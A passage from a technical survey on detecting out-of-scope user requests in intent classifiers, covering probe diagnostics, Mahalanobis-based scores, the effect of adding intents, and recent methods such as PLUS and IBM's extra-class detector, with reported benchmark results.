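3. Train a linear classifier (a probe) on half of these vectors to separate the two groups, and measure its AUROC on the other half.
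4. Do the same with vectors from the unmodified encoder.
5. Compare both results with the AUROC of the detector's own score on the same utterances.

If the detector's score does badly, the two probes point to the likely cause:

| Probe on fine-tuned features | Probe on unmodified features | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| high AUROC | high AUROC | the score weights the directions badly | a different score |
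| low AUROC | high AUROC | fine-tuning lost the distinction | different training, or a second encoder |
| low AUROC | low AUROC | the pretrained encoder never made the distinction, or the intents overlap | a better encoder or clearer intents |

With 768 features and a few hundred utterances, a linear probe can fit its training half perfectly, so it needs regularisation, and only its result on the other half counts. A low result doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a curved boundary might still separate the held-out intents from the supported ones. A high result can be too optimistic, because the probe was trained on examples of these particular held-out intents. Comparing each held-out intent with its nearest supported neighbour, rather than with all supported intents at once, keeps easy pairs from hiding the difficult ones.

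Both causes contributed in Li and colleagues' experiments on four ImageNet classifiers. On the harder OOD datasets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. Keeping only the most useful principal components, chosen with the help of OOD images, raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by over 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, bad weighting explained nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

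Bad weighting is therefore worth fixing, but supported requests alone do not show how. The most useful components differed between OOD datasets. For one of the transformers, the 32 components that best exposed near-OOD photographs made the score considerably worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. A better Gaussian fit does not solve this either. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix on the features of another ImageNet network. With each step, the Gaussian model fitted the ID data worse, but detection improved.

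### The effect of more intents

Each intent a developer adds gives an unsupported request another mean to be close to. Talur and colleagues found this pattern on CLINC150, where detection got worse as they added intents. They explain that more supported examples end up near the boundary with the unsupported requests, which causes errors in any method with a fixed threshold.

Adding intents makes unsupported requests harder to detect, partly because of how the Mahalanobis score is calculated. The score is a minimum over the intents, so if the encoder and Σ are unchanged, a new intent can lower a request's score but never raise it. Supported requests are already close to their own intent's mean, so their scores change little, while the scores of unsupported requests fall. A developer who adds intents should therefore reset the threshold on held-out requests, and should expect to miss more unsupported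 requests even then.

The number of intents matters less than which topics the new ones cover. The 12-intent and three-intent versions of ROSTD have the same OOD sentences, and in Podolskiy and colleagues' tests RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 99.8% on both. The 12 intents only divide the same topics of alarms, reminders and weather more finely. In CLINC150, going from three intents to 150 adds new domains.

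Supporting related intents might even help detection. If an assistant supports both sending and reading messages, its encoder has to learn features that separate the two, and those features might also help it detect a request to delete a message. Li and colleagues provide some indirect support from images, where pretraining on many classes generally improves detection because the model learns more varied features. But the improvement is slow. On near-OOD photographs, even a very large model pretrained on images from across the internet fell more than 5% AUROC short of the oracle.

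Published comparisons across different numbers of known intents can be misleading. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* reports, like Xu and colleagues, that the F1 on unknown intents falls as the share of known intents rises, but the changing mix of test queries could be the cause. On BANKING77, its method falls from 94.0 with 25% of intents known to 88.2 with 50% and 86.5 with 75%. A detector that caught 95% of unknown queries and rejected 10% of known ones in all three settings would score about 96, 93 and 84, so the decline is not evidence that the task gets harder. AUROC or the FPR at 95% would be better measures because neither depends on the mix.

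### Recent attempts on text

The same 2026 paper is the most recent attempt on intents among these sources, and BANKING77 with held-out intents is a near-OOD test. Its method starts from a small sentence encoder without fine-tuning, so training on the supported intents cannot remove anything from the features. It works as follows:

1. Normalise the feature vectors and split each intent's training utterances into two clusters.
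2. For each cluster, compute the mean and the variance of every feature, ignoring the covariances. The distance to a cluster is then a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal matrix.
3. Give each cluster a radius, equal to the average distance of its training utterances plus a multiple λ of their standard deviation.
4. Divide a new request's distance to each cluster by that cluster's radius, and reject the request if every result is above 1.

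Unlike the original score, this method doesn't assume that each intent forms a single cluster or that all intents share the same variances. With 75% of the BANKING77 intents known, it reached an F1 of 86.5 on unknown intents, compared with 69.4 for the best of the earlier methods and 46.1 for MSP.

However, most of that lead remained when the researchers removed the cluster detector and let the next stage, a small fine-tuned language model, do the rejecting, which gave an F1 of 84.2. On CLINC150 the cluster detector raised the F1 much more, from 66.5 to 87.1. The researchers also used some unsupported queries to choose λ. Their system classified the supported intents of BANKING77 worse than the earlier methods did, with an F1 of 70.3 against 86.4 for one of them. They attribute this to the separate classification models, which a developer could replace.

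### A subspace signal tested on images

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, propose PLUS, a signal that a developer adds to an existing score. They argue that far-OOD images fail to activate the features typical of the predicted class, while near-OOD images activate them much as ID images do. Any remaining differences between near-OOD and ID images should then show up in how they activate those features.

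PLUS first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For each class, it selects the 16 directions most active on that class's training images and computes the class's own mean and covariance matrix within the 16-dimensional subspace they span. For a new image, it computes the Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class within that class's subspace. It then standardises this distance and the existing score on ID validation images, and adds half of the standardised distance to the standardised score.

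The signal improved near-OOD detection in all 126 combinations of 18 existing scores and seven image networks. The table gives near-OOD AUROCs for ImageNet classifiers.

| Existing score | Vision transformer | With PLUS | ResNet-50 | With PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.5% | 78.1% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| kNN | 73.9% | 78.6% | 68.6% | 75.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 79.0% | 80.9% | 55.4% | 68.5% |
| RMD | 80.0% | 81.5% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
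| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9% | 81.1% | 74.7% | 78.2% |

The gains are reliable but leave a wide gap. On the vision transformer, Mahalanobis++ with PLUS reaches 81.1% on near-OOD images and 92.3% on far-OOD images. The far-OOD figure is a point higher without PLUS.

The signal's benefit depends on both the choice of directions and a separate covariance matrix for each class. Adding the signal to Mahalanobis++ brought no gain when it used 16 random directions per class. When it used the right directions but one covariance matrix for all classes, most of the gain on ResNet-50 disappeared. Linderman and colleagues had found that separate covariance matrices in the full feature space overfit badly on ImageNet. Shin and Kim avoid this by estimating them in only 16 dimensions.

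Shin and Kim tested PLUS only on ImageNet classifiers, but its small subspace would suit intents. The 100 training utterances per intent in CLINC150 could be enough to estimate the 136 distinct entries of a 16 × 16 covariance matrix, though five per intent could not. The dictionary of 6,144 directions is harder to transfer, because CLINC150 has only 15,000 utterances to learn it from. Shin and Kim also tried choosing the directions by principal component analysis within each class. This did slightly better on the two main transformers and worse on ResNet-50, so it would be a reasonable first choice for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Like any score on the features, PLUS can help only if they still contain the distinction between supported and unsupported requests after fine-tuning, which the probe test can check beforehand.

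### Naming the neighbours in advance

A developer who can guess which related but unsupported requests users will make can also collect examples of them. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes how IBM's platform for building virtual assistants handles unsupported requests. According to the paper, supported and unsupported requests in business chatbots often belong to the same domain, and chatbot designers expect the software to tell them apart.

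They gathered eight public intent datasets, held out intents with about a quarter of the training examples wherever a dataset had no near-OOD queries, and let the detectors train on examples of those intents. One detector treats all unsupported requests as one extra class. The other reduces the classifier's confidence according to how far the request is from its nearest neighbour among the stored examples:

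final confidence = (1 − f(distance)) × confidence

Above a cosine distance of 0.5, f equals the distance. Below that, it falls towards zero faster than the distance does. The assistant rejects a request if the final confidence is under 0.2. With an initial confidence of 0.9, a request at distance 0.8 has a final confidence of 0.18 and is rejected, while one at distance 0.6 has a final confidence of 0.36 and is accepted. If the nearest stored example is an unsupported request, the method adds a constant to the distance, so it can reject a request that lies close to the supported intents.

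| Detector | Near-OOD requests caught | Far-OOD requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for unsupported requests | 92.8% | 32.7% |
| Reduced confidence | 80.8% | 71.4% |

The extra class works well on near-OOD requests because its training examples come from the same held-out intents as the test queries. It does badly on far-OOD requests, which were almost absent from the training data. Larson and colleagues' extra class had a similar weakness on CLINC150, where the unsupported queries have little in common. In an image test by Li and colleagues, a classifier whose extra class was trained on cups and skyscrapers detected bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice, which look more like the porcupines among its known classes.

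These results support using an extra class for a short list of foreseeable unsupported requests that resemble supported ones, and a distance score for everything else. For an assistant that can only send messages, the list might include reading and deleting them. Qian and colleagues combine the extra class and the distance score in one formula. Real traffic is likely to be harder than their averages suggest, because their method's AUROC was 82.8% on three small, unbalanced datasets meant to resemble real deployments, compared with an average of 92.6% over the whole collection.
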